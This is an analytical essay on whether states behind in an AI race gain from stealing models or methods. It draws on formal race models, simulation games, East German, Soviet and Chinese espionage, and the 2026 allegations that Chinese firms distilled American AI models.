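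A stolen AI model might also speed up the thief's own research. *Against racing to AGI* describes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI contributes to advances that make it better at AI research, so progress accelerates. Suppose a model with a capability of 100 can replace the researchers whom the trailing state moved into espionage. The state then grows 50% a year after the theft and stays level with the leader. Even if the same model helped the leader grow 80% a year, the trailing state would still have twice the capability it would have reached without the theft.

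That requires chips as well as weights, since AI researchers need computing power to run and to test their ideas.

The case for a single decisive theft also depends on the race having a finish line. People who expect one often mean a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of all the others. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first developer of human-level AI would gain that much power. If it would not, losing would be less frightening, because the losers could catch up later. The paper compares this with economic growth, where countries compete but nobody reaches a final goal. In that kind of competition, the later years of the table matter most.

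### A trailing state that cuts corners

Formal models of technology races are mostly about when states will deploy a technology before they know how to do so safely. None of the models described here includes theft as a choice, so any conclusions about theft drawn from them are inferences.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that each want to be the first to use a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from one to three and, whatever it does, a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. At level three, the technology works and is safe. Before that, a state can wait or deploy a version that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster, and a state that loses the race loses a smaller amount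 e, called enmity.

A trailing state that has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners will wait. The danger comes from a state that is behind, cares a lot about losing and has technology that might just be good enough. It deploys early because it is unlikely to win otherwise. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely, and the risk of disaster would fall.

In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge at every stage of the race if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above that, the trailing state may hold back.

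A trailing state can therefore use a weaker AI sooner instead of researching or stealing a better one. Theft might make this less attractive by moving the state up a level. Stafford and colleagues consider a world in which hackers can obtain any secret. Two hostile states at the same level would then take fewer risks than if one were behind. But states that had been too weak to compete could become dangerous, and a leader that expected to lose its advantage might rush to use it.

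In this model, a state's knowledge determines both how capable an AI system it can deploy and how safely it can do so. Stolen algorithmic insights might add to both capability and safety. Stolen weights would give the thief the leader's capability without the understanding that came from building the system, a combination that cannot occur in the model. The reassuring result about states that catch up is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when weights are stolen.

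### A partial theft can backfire

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state has a fixed capability and chooses how much performance to sacrifice for safety. A state's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two states' performance, as in Hirshleifer's difference form. The winner deploys its technology, and the probability that no disaster follows equals the winner's safety level. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in performance is then worth a larger sacrifice of safety.

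Espionage appears in the paper as one reason states might know each other's capabilities, and as a subject for future work. A spy who brings back no technology may still find out how far ahead a rival is, which can matter a great deal. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, with hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built its own rapidly. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

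States compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but cut back on safety when they learn they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, mutual knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

The extreme case, in which capabilities are known and the better performer always wins, has simple formulas. If Δ is the gap in capability and η is enmity, then

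leader's safety = Δ/η

trailing state's payoff = (1 − η) × Δ/η

as long as Δ is less than η. Payoffs are measured so that victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. With η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the trailing state's payoff is 0.05.

Suppose a theft narrows the gap to 0.09, a step that Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model, and the leader responds by cutting its safety to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. The trailing state's payoff falls to 0.01, because it still loses the race and the winner is now more reckless. An exact copy would be worse, because with no gap neither side takes any safety precautions and disaster is certain. The trailing state would gain only by overtaking the leader, which it can't do with a copy alone.

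No real race is this decisive, and with a lower m the leader has less reason to abandon safety. The leader also has to know that the gap has narrowed, and it may not discover a theft for years. But the example shows why a trailing state that fears an AI disaster might not want to be just behind the leader.

### Whether rivals speed up or hold back

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries each make one decision, whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal or an accelerated pace. AGI here means AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to the economy and the military. The first country to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability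 x, which is less than a half.

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would get at the normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 20, neither gains by accelerating alone, so both can keep to the normal pace if each trusts the other to do so.

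Abraham and colleagues do not include theft, but they acknowledge leaving out the advantages of coming second, which could include theft. If the loser expects to copy the winner's AGI afterwards, B is higher. Raising B from 20 to 60 halves the left side to 8, so neither country needs to accelerate even at c = 10. The prospect of theft could therefore slow a race, but only if the loser can still steal after losing, which a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would presumably prevent.

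They also examine a race that continues for an unknown number of rounds, with smaller returns from AI along the way. Let p be the probability that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. If countries stick to one pace throughout, both keep to the normal pace when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is the return per round when both go at the normal pace, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. In the example with c = 10, the second bracket is 6. If p is 0.5, the normal pace has to return 6 units more per round than acceleration. If p is 0.9, two thirds of a unit is enough. As in the growth illustration, a gamble on an early finish is less attractive when the race is likely to last.

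In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when rival firms would slow down voluntarily. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant rate. When the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that never falls as the gap grows.

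In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but the pattern of restraint they study is not. At intermediate levels of risk both are equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing firm always develops at full speed. The leading firm goes as far beyond the safe level as it finds worthwhile, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

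A pause by the leader reduces the value of theft. If the leader in the growth illustration stopped at 100, a state at 50 would reach that level through its own research in about 1.7 years. Theft would save the state only that time and leave it with a smaller research programme. The firms in the model advance only through their own development, so this conclusion about theft is also an inference.

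Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A secret theft could cause the same problem, since the leader wouldn't know how close its rival was. Spies who observe without stealing might make restraint easier by revealing what a rival has hidden.

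### Theft in simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists theft among the most common events in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. In each turn, a team can take two policy actions, such as a hacking operation or a treaty proposal, and it decides separately how to use its AI research capacity. A team that spies therefore gives up another policy action but not necessarily any research. Theft requires less sacrifice in the game than it does for a state that has to move people out of its laboratories to spy.

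Theft was often decisive late in the game. By then, one bloc surprisingly often led in cyber power and the other in AI research. The bloc with better hackers could sometimes steal the other's secrets even when companies and governments had pooled their defences. If this happened in the last turn, the leader had no time to pull ahead again, as in the illustration where the race ends early.

Trailing teams also responded in other ways. In quite a few games, the second-place bloc attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. In others, several teams reached that AI in the final turn, so there was no single winner to steal from.

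The games are better evidence of what informed people would think of trying than of what would work. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included participants who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, but only 17 of the 43 had a completed record form. Dice helped decide whether an attack succeeded, and building up cyber power was one way to win. The three people who ran the sessions had designed the game and helped write the paper. How often theft succeeded in the games therefore partly reflects how easy the designers thought it was.

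### What it would take to make theft unprofitable

The leader can try to make theft fail or to make a successful theft worth less. In the growth illustration, how much the leader needs to do depends on when the trailing state expects the race to end.

The leader can respond with better protection, which lowers the chance that theft succeeds. A failed attempt leaves the trailing state at 50 and growing 10% a year. If the state expects the race to end in one year, theft is worthwhile on average only when the chance of success is above 36%. That threshold rises to 86% for a two-year race, and for a three-year race no chance is high enough. If the state thinks only three months remain, an 8% chance is sufficient. A leader that seems about to win therefore needs much better security than one in a long competition.

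Sanctions reduce what the thief can do with its copy. To cancel the gain from a successful theft, they would have to lower the thief's capability by about 32% after one year but only 7% after two. If the leader has only an even chance of discovering the theft and identifying who did it, the losses have to be twice as large for the same average effect. The threat of sanctions also has to depend on the theft, because a state that loses its chips either way has no reason to refrain from stealing.

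Retaliation raises a similar problem. In one version of the RAND model, both countries keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The threat works if the race will probably continue for many rounds and mutual restraint leaves both better off in the meantime. It is weak when the race is nearly over, because there is little time left to punish anyone. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to deter a rival by threatening to sabotage or destroy its data centres. Such an attack would stop the thief from running a stolen model, but a threat to start a conflict over a copied file may be hard to believe. Players of Intelligence Rising seemed to think cyber operations broke fewer norms than military force did.

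Less openness can encourage theft. If the leader stops publishing its methods, theft becomes harder, but so does the trailing state's own research. Suppose this lowers the trailing state's growth through research from 50% to 30% a year. A successful theft is then better than research for 4.1 years instead of 2.2. Secrecy deters theft only if it reduces the chance of success enough to outweigh this longer advantage.

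Secrecy also deprives the leader of help from outside contributors. The open-source model of Mladenovic and colleagues does not include theft, so rivals learn only from what a developer publishes. Adding theft to the model can strengthen the case for publishing. In the earlier example, publishing would bring the leader 5 units and its closest rival 20. If that rival could steal 16 of the 20 anyway, publishing would give it only 4 more than secrecy does. That is less than the 5 the leader would receive, so the leader would gain by publishing.

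The leader may also offer some technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the trailing state gives up the most dangerous research and the leader shares other discoveries. The paper compares this bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy.

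Regular payments would work less well than shared technology in the model. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the trailing state would foresee this. A single large payment would fail because the trailing state could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the trailing state strong enough to return to the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

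In this model, too, the trailing state cannot choose to steal. If it could, the leader would have to offer more than the trailing state could expect to steal, or be able to tell whether it was also stealing what the bargain withheld.

### Replies that slow the leader

Protecting AI from theft may also slow down the people who build it. Researchers who can't share code across teams or hire freely will probably make slower progress. Sanctions could also make the leader's companies lose customers, leaving them less money for research.

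Suppose that such measures prevent all theft but reduce the leader's growth from 50% to 30% a year. The trailing state does its own research and continues to grow at 50%. After three years the leader is at 220 and the trailing state at 169, so the trailing state has risen from 50% of the leader's capability to 77%. It would overtake the leader just under five years after the measures began.

If the leader had done nothing, and the trailing state had stolen once and cut its research, the trailing state would be at only 39% after three years. A leader that cares about its relative position would then have done better to tolerate the theft. (This assumes that the theft itself doesn't slow the leader, although Kao and Tadepalli's findings suggest that it might.)

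The comparison changes if the trailing state can steal without cutting its research, for example because its intelligence service has a separate budget. After a successful theft, it would grow as fast as the leader and stay level with it. Over three years, the leader would be better off preventing that theft even if security reduced its growth to as little as 19% a year. Before accepting a large slowdown for security, a leader therefore needs to know whether theft is replacing its rival's research or adding to it.

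## Did earlier trailing states catch up by stealing technology?

In the growth illustration, a trailing state soon fell further behind if it cut its own research to steal, but stayed level with the leader if it could steal without cutting research. Three historical cases give some idea of which outcome is more likely. East Germany stole industrial technology from the West on a large scale and left unusually complete records. The Soviet Union used stolen American designs to build its first atomic bomb. China has tried to copy American stealth fighters, which are much harder to build than the weapons earlier rivals copied.

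### East Germany's informants in the West

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the technical information that its informants in the West delivered. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used it to estimate how much the spying raised East German productivity in a working paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017). The *American Economic Review* published a revised version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020).

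The database lists 189,725 items that 2,968 informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. The typical informant delivered four, while one who worked at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. Many informants were mid-ranking engineers in Western companies. East German state firms could tell the Stasi what they wanted. In November 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and by September 1988 informants had delivered part of the request.

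Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, which allowed Glitz and Meyersson to assign 151,627 items to 16 sectors. For each sector, they compared the amount of information that arrived over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the productivity gap over the next three years. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, for changes that affected all sectors at once, and for patent applications as a rough measure of each country's own research.

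The productivity gap narrowed more in sectors that had received more information. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced the ratio of West German to East German productivity by nearly 7% over three years.

This could be misleading if the Stasi had placed its informants in sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the flow they would expect from informants already active in 1970, and separately using the drop in information after productive informants stopped delivering. Both methods gave larger effects. They also compared West Germany's productivity with that of 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen information. These productivity gaps had no significant link with the flow of information, except a weak one for Luxembourg.

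The table gives West German productivity as a multiple of East German productivity, converted from the working paper's figures.

| | All industry | Computers and electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 1989 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1989, estimated without espionage | 3.1 | 6.6 |

On these figures, East German industry without espionage would have been about as far behind in 1989 as in 1972. About two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics. The gap in computers and electronics grew despite the spying, but it would have grown much more without it.

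Glitz and Meyersson's published estimate for industry as a whole is that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without espionage, about twice the roughly 6% in their working paper. Even by the larger estimate, East Germany remained far behind West Germany. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the published result as productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

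### Where the stolen information helped

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German sectors gained more from an item of information the less they trailed West Germany. This is the opposite of the simplest model of copying, in which the states furthest behind gain the most. In the sectors closest to West Germany's level, an item of information narrowed the gap about three times as much as in the next-closest group, while in the sectors furthest behind it had no measurable effect.

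They suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what they received. That fits the version of the model in which a state steals methods, because these are worth more to a state with better research of its own. But the comparison is between sectors of one country, and the pattern may not hold between countries.

Most of the spying probably achieved little. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items rated "valuable" or "average" had no measurable effect. But items with low ratings also seemed to help, so either the ratings or the estimates based on them are not fully reliable.

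West German productivity did not suffer measurably, although Kao and Tadepalli found losses among American firms. The difference is presumably because East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers.

### Did espionage replace East German research?

Stolen technology replaced some of East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information was associated with a fall in patenting of about half the East German average, though the estimate is imprecise. In Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, the lost research cancelled roughly a quarter of what espionage would otherwise have added to productivity.

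Patents are an imperfect measure of research because a firm that copies a Western design has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to make the copy. But the Stasi estimated that espionage had saved the economy about 75 million East German marks in research spending, which suggests that the fall in patents partly reflected a fall in research.

Stolen information also led firms to invest more. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The Economic and Political Effects of Espionage* describes a follow-up study of 142 East German combines, the large groups that the state organised its firms into. When the inflow of stolen information rose by 10 percentage points, output over the next five years rose by 1.0%, exports by 0.8% and material investments by 3.3%. There was no measurable change in employment or the mix of skills.

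Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of West German industrial espionage on any meaningful scale, so East Germany almost certainly devoted a larger share of its resources to stealing industrial technology than West Germany did. This fits the paradox of power but supports it only weakly. The basic model counts guarding as well as stealing, and nobody has a figure for what West Germany spent on protecting its companies. East Germany also had another reason to steal, since a Western embargo kept it from buying much of the technology it wanted.

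East Germany also did not have to spend much on espionage. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch said its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Its technical section had around 260 full-time staff. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that industrial espionage brought a benefit of about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988, but they warn that the cost figures are uncertain. The average return seems to have been very high even if the true cost was ten times greater. But a few excellent reports produced most of the benefit, so another informant might have added very little.

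### Keeping up or catching up

Kristie Macrakis, a historian at Georgia Tech who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, judged East German industrial espionage ultimately a failure. She argued that secrecy hindered the openness that good science needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as more resources went into theft. Glitz and Meyersson, by contrast, call the programme a success.

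Whether East Germany's spying succeeded depends on the standard used. The country did better than it would have without spying, but its leaders wanted it to become a world leader in computing, and it fell far short. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader". According to Macrakis, East German spies had early successes, including the copying of IBM's 360 mainframe, but progress stalled when the country tried to make advanced memory chips.

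Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, is more sceptical about the Stasi's competence. He uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to argue that the agency was better at collecting observations than at interpreting them. One man's career is limited evidence against an estimate that covers 16 sectors, but it may help explain why so much of the information had no measurable effect.

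East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, so we can't tell how long its gains would have lasted. Preliminary results from the follow-up study suggest that firms that had received more stolen information were more likely to find private owners after reunification, so some of the benefit may have outlasted the state.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. By then, spies had passed it about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The material included methods for enriching uranium and plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Two spies separately supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test.

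That design was especially useful to the Soviet Union because its uranium ore was low-grade. The Western Allies had been buying up the world's high-quality ore to prevent other countries from building a bomb. Enriching enough uranium from low-grade ore for the simpler type of bomb would have been slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for producing plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to use plutonium in a bomb. The theft therefore weakened the Allies' attempt to control materials, much as stolen training methods might help a state that is short of chips.

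The Soviet Union learned how to build the bomb partly from spies and partly from a public report. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It left out important details but revealed the scale of the effort and the main methods. The historian Michael Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used it as a checklist and a primer, while information from spies filled some of the gaps.

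Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimated two to three years. Gordin considers it an open question whether it saved any, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously. They were careful because the material might have been American disinformation, and the project's leaders believed they could be executed if the first test failed.

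Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so some saving seems likely, but Holloway's figure is a historian's judgement, not a calculation. Gordin accepts that spying at least removed a lot of uncertainty. A government that knows which method will work can put its resources into it instead of paying for several alternatives.

Espionage aided Soviet research on the atomic bomb but did not replace it. Soviet physicists were among the best in the world and could probably have built a bomb within a few years on their own. The government drafted thousands of engineers and workers into the project, and they had to produce the plutonium themselves because a design was useless without it.

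No reliable figure exists for what Soviet intelligence spent on stealing atomic secrets, but it was probably a very small part of what the bomb cost, because most of the spies were communists who acted out of conviction. The Soviet Union had little atomic technology for the United States to steal, so it probably devoted a larger share of its effort to theft than the United States did. But a few well-placed volunteers affected the outcome more than either side's effort or budget.

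The leading state's security also had the wrong priorities. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, worried a lot that Congress would discover its enormous cost. He later testified that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared responsibility for catching spies.

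The Soviet test permanently ended the American nuclear monopoly, because the Soviet Union now had the people and plants to make more bombs. But the United States still had ten times as many intercontinental missiles in 1961.

A gain of two or three years may still have had large consequences. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the United States from intervening. If the Soviet Union had built the bomb later, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

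### Why stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships

Many scholars of international relations believe that a country behind in military technology can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research, an idea known as the "advantage of backwardness". Some American officials have feared this. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, warned that cyber espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", The Washington Post reported.

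Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that trailing states can no longer save much time or money by imitating the most advanced weapons, because weapons have become so much more complex. Before the First World War, they note, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British naval superiority. China, by contrast, was still struggling to match American stealth fighters when they wrote.

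If each part of a machine works 99.99% of the time and the machine fails when any part fails, a machine with 100 parts works 99% of the time, but one with 10,000 parts works only 37% of the time. A copy that is nearly right may therefore be useless. In a later article, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They say China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

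Much of the knowledge needed to get such details right is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) makes what seems to be the strongest reply. It accepts the argument for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but notes that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. A country doesn't need the best fighter to threaten a rival, and it may gain more from copying cheaper weapons that endanger the rival's airfields than from having its own aircraft.

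Another objection is that copying is harder for some states than for others. Germany was already a leading industrial power when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China's aircraft industry was less advanced than America's. The contrast between the two cases may therefore be due partly to the imitators, not only to the weapons. An imitator can also improve. CNAS, an American think tank, observed in 2019 that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology, but warned that China might, because its technological capabilities were growing as fast as its economy. All these judgements date from 2019, so they are little guide to how close China has come since.

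By 2019, stealing weapon designs had not closed China's gap with the United States in fighter aircraft. Theft had evidently not replaced China's own work either, since Chinese firms were trying to develop the engines and software they lacked. Nobody outside the two governments can compare how much China spends on stealing designs with how much the United States spends on stealing or protecting them.

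The Gillis' argument applies more to the methods for building the next model, which involve many details and a lot of tacit knowledge, than to stolen model weights, which nobody has to manufacture again.

### Famous successes and forgotten failures

These cases are not a random sample, and people remember thefts that changed history better than thefts that achieved nothing. In the sixth century, for example, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China and helped the Byzantine Empire break the Chinese monopoly on silk. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, American spies searched Britain for new machines, and the United States later became the world's leading industrial power.

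The American example is the most encouraging for a trailing state, because the United States overtook Britain. But the spies also recruited skilled workers who could operate and maintain the machines. Kao and Tadepalli mention that American chemical companies similarly reached the technological frontier in the nineteenth century by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. The United States also had abundant land and a rapidly growing market, so it might well have overtaken Britain without any theft.

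Even among Soviet cases, the atomic bomb is an unusually favourable example. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), successful Soviet operations against Western industry often led to technical dead ends because the economy had trouble using what the spies brought back. Unlike an ordinary Soviet factory, the bomb project had first-rate scientists and almost unlimited political support.

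Modern data have a different bias, because Kao and Tadepalli collected their cases from prosecutions and publicly disclosed intrusions, which leave out undiscovered thefts. If the most skilful spies are the least likely to be caught, such data may understate what theft can achieve. But victims may be more likely to report costly thefts, which would bias the data the other way.

Their export figures add to the doubt about whether thieves gain what victims lose. In the ten years after a theft, American exports in the affected sectors fell by about 40%, and world exports in those sectors fell by about 10%. If the beneficiaries had taken over all the lost sales, world exports would not have fallen. But these estimates are uncertain, and a country might use stolen technology at home or in its armed forces without exporting more.

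The East German records avoid part of the problem because they include useless deliveries as well as valuable ones. But East Germany was well placed to spy. It shared a language and a border with its main target, and before 1961 migration between the two countries gave its spies an easy way into the West.

By Glitz and Meyersson's figures, East Germany ended the Cold War with roughly a third of West Germany's industrial productivity. Kao and Tadepalli's statement that it "kept pace" with West Germany through espionage can therefore make the espionage sound more successful than it was.

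## What does the copying of American AI models since 2024 show?

Chinese companies have allegedly copied American AI models by distillation since at least late 2024, and Chinese models have come much closer to American ones over the same period. This record is a natural place to test the paradox of power, though the fit is imperfect because the accused are companies rather than a government dividing its budget, and because distillation gives them some of a model's abilities but not its weights.

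### The accusations

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI made millions of requests to the leading American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly obtained billions of tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read and write.

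The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They claim that it makes development much faster and cheaper, though their summary gives no figures for either saving. They also think the Chinese government likely knew about the copying. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies do not claim the government directed it.

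In February, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had accused three of the six in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 such accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The table combines the agencies' allegations with Anthropic's figures, which AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists by company.

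| Company | Models it allegedly distilled | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, for its R1 and V3 models | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and others | Over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini, for M2 | Over 13 million exchanges with Claude |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, for Qwen | About 25,000 accounts |
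| StepFun | Claude and GPT, for Step 4 | – |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have made a mistake.

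Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would probably also have required the American companies to show the other side more of their evidence.

There is better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, because some of them have written about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article that The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used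 these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic version in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced the training material.

These documents show that the practice is widespread and that some researchers felt no need to hide it, but not that it is central to any company's strategy.

### China's denial and counter-claim

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. The ministry described distillation as a normal practice that American companies use too. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

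Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry also made a counter-claim in July, saying it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September the ministry added that some of these companies had disclosed this themselves, but it named none.

The counter-claim is plausible, since many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Distilling a published model may not break any agreement, whereas the American agencies accuse the six companies of violating terms of use. But if the ministry is right, the leader can also gain from copying the trailing side's models.

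American companies disagree about how serious the problem is. According to Caixin, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. These companies have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run freely available models.

### Threats of sanctions

The White House first accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April 2026 memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. The Entity List is the American government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain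 technology.

American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month, according to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

By mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China (WFTV, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

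These measures may slow Chinese developers, but they give them little reason to stop distilling, because a company that stops doesn't get its chips back. The measures may even encourage distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers short of computing power because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. A developer can train on an American model's answer to a hard question as often as it likes.

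This fits the earlier conclusion that chip controls could reduce the incentive to steal weights but not the incentive to obtain methods that use chips efficiently.

### What the copying costs

The paradox of power concerns the share of its resources that each side devotes to taking. Nobody has published that share for any of the six companies, but rough upper estimates are possible for two.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. If DeepSeek paid $1 for each of its 150,000 exchanges with Claude, which is probably too high, the total would be $150,000, or 0.03% of the hardware spending. If it bought a hundred times as much from all American developers together, the cost would still be only 3% of the hardware spending.

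In Alibaba's case, the 25,000 accounts would have cost $60 million if each cost $200 a month and ran for a year. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, roughly a quarter of the number sellers had requested. The approved chips included 75,000 for Alibaba. An approval isn't a completed sale, but at an assumed $25,000 each, Alibaba's chips would cost nearly $1.9 billion, and the accounts about 3% of that.

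These estimates leave out the engineers who choose the questions and filter the answers. It isn't obvious how to count their work, because turning copied answers into a better model is partly taking and partly production.

The estimates are also relevant to DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of the distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the omission is probably small. DeepSeek said in its own report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research, which probably cost far more.

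### A small expense can matter a lot

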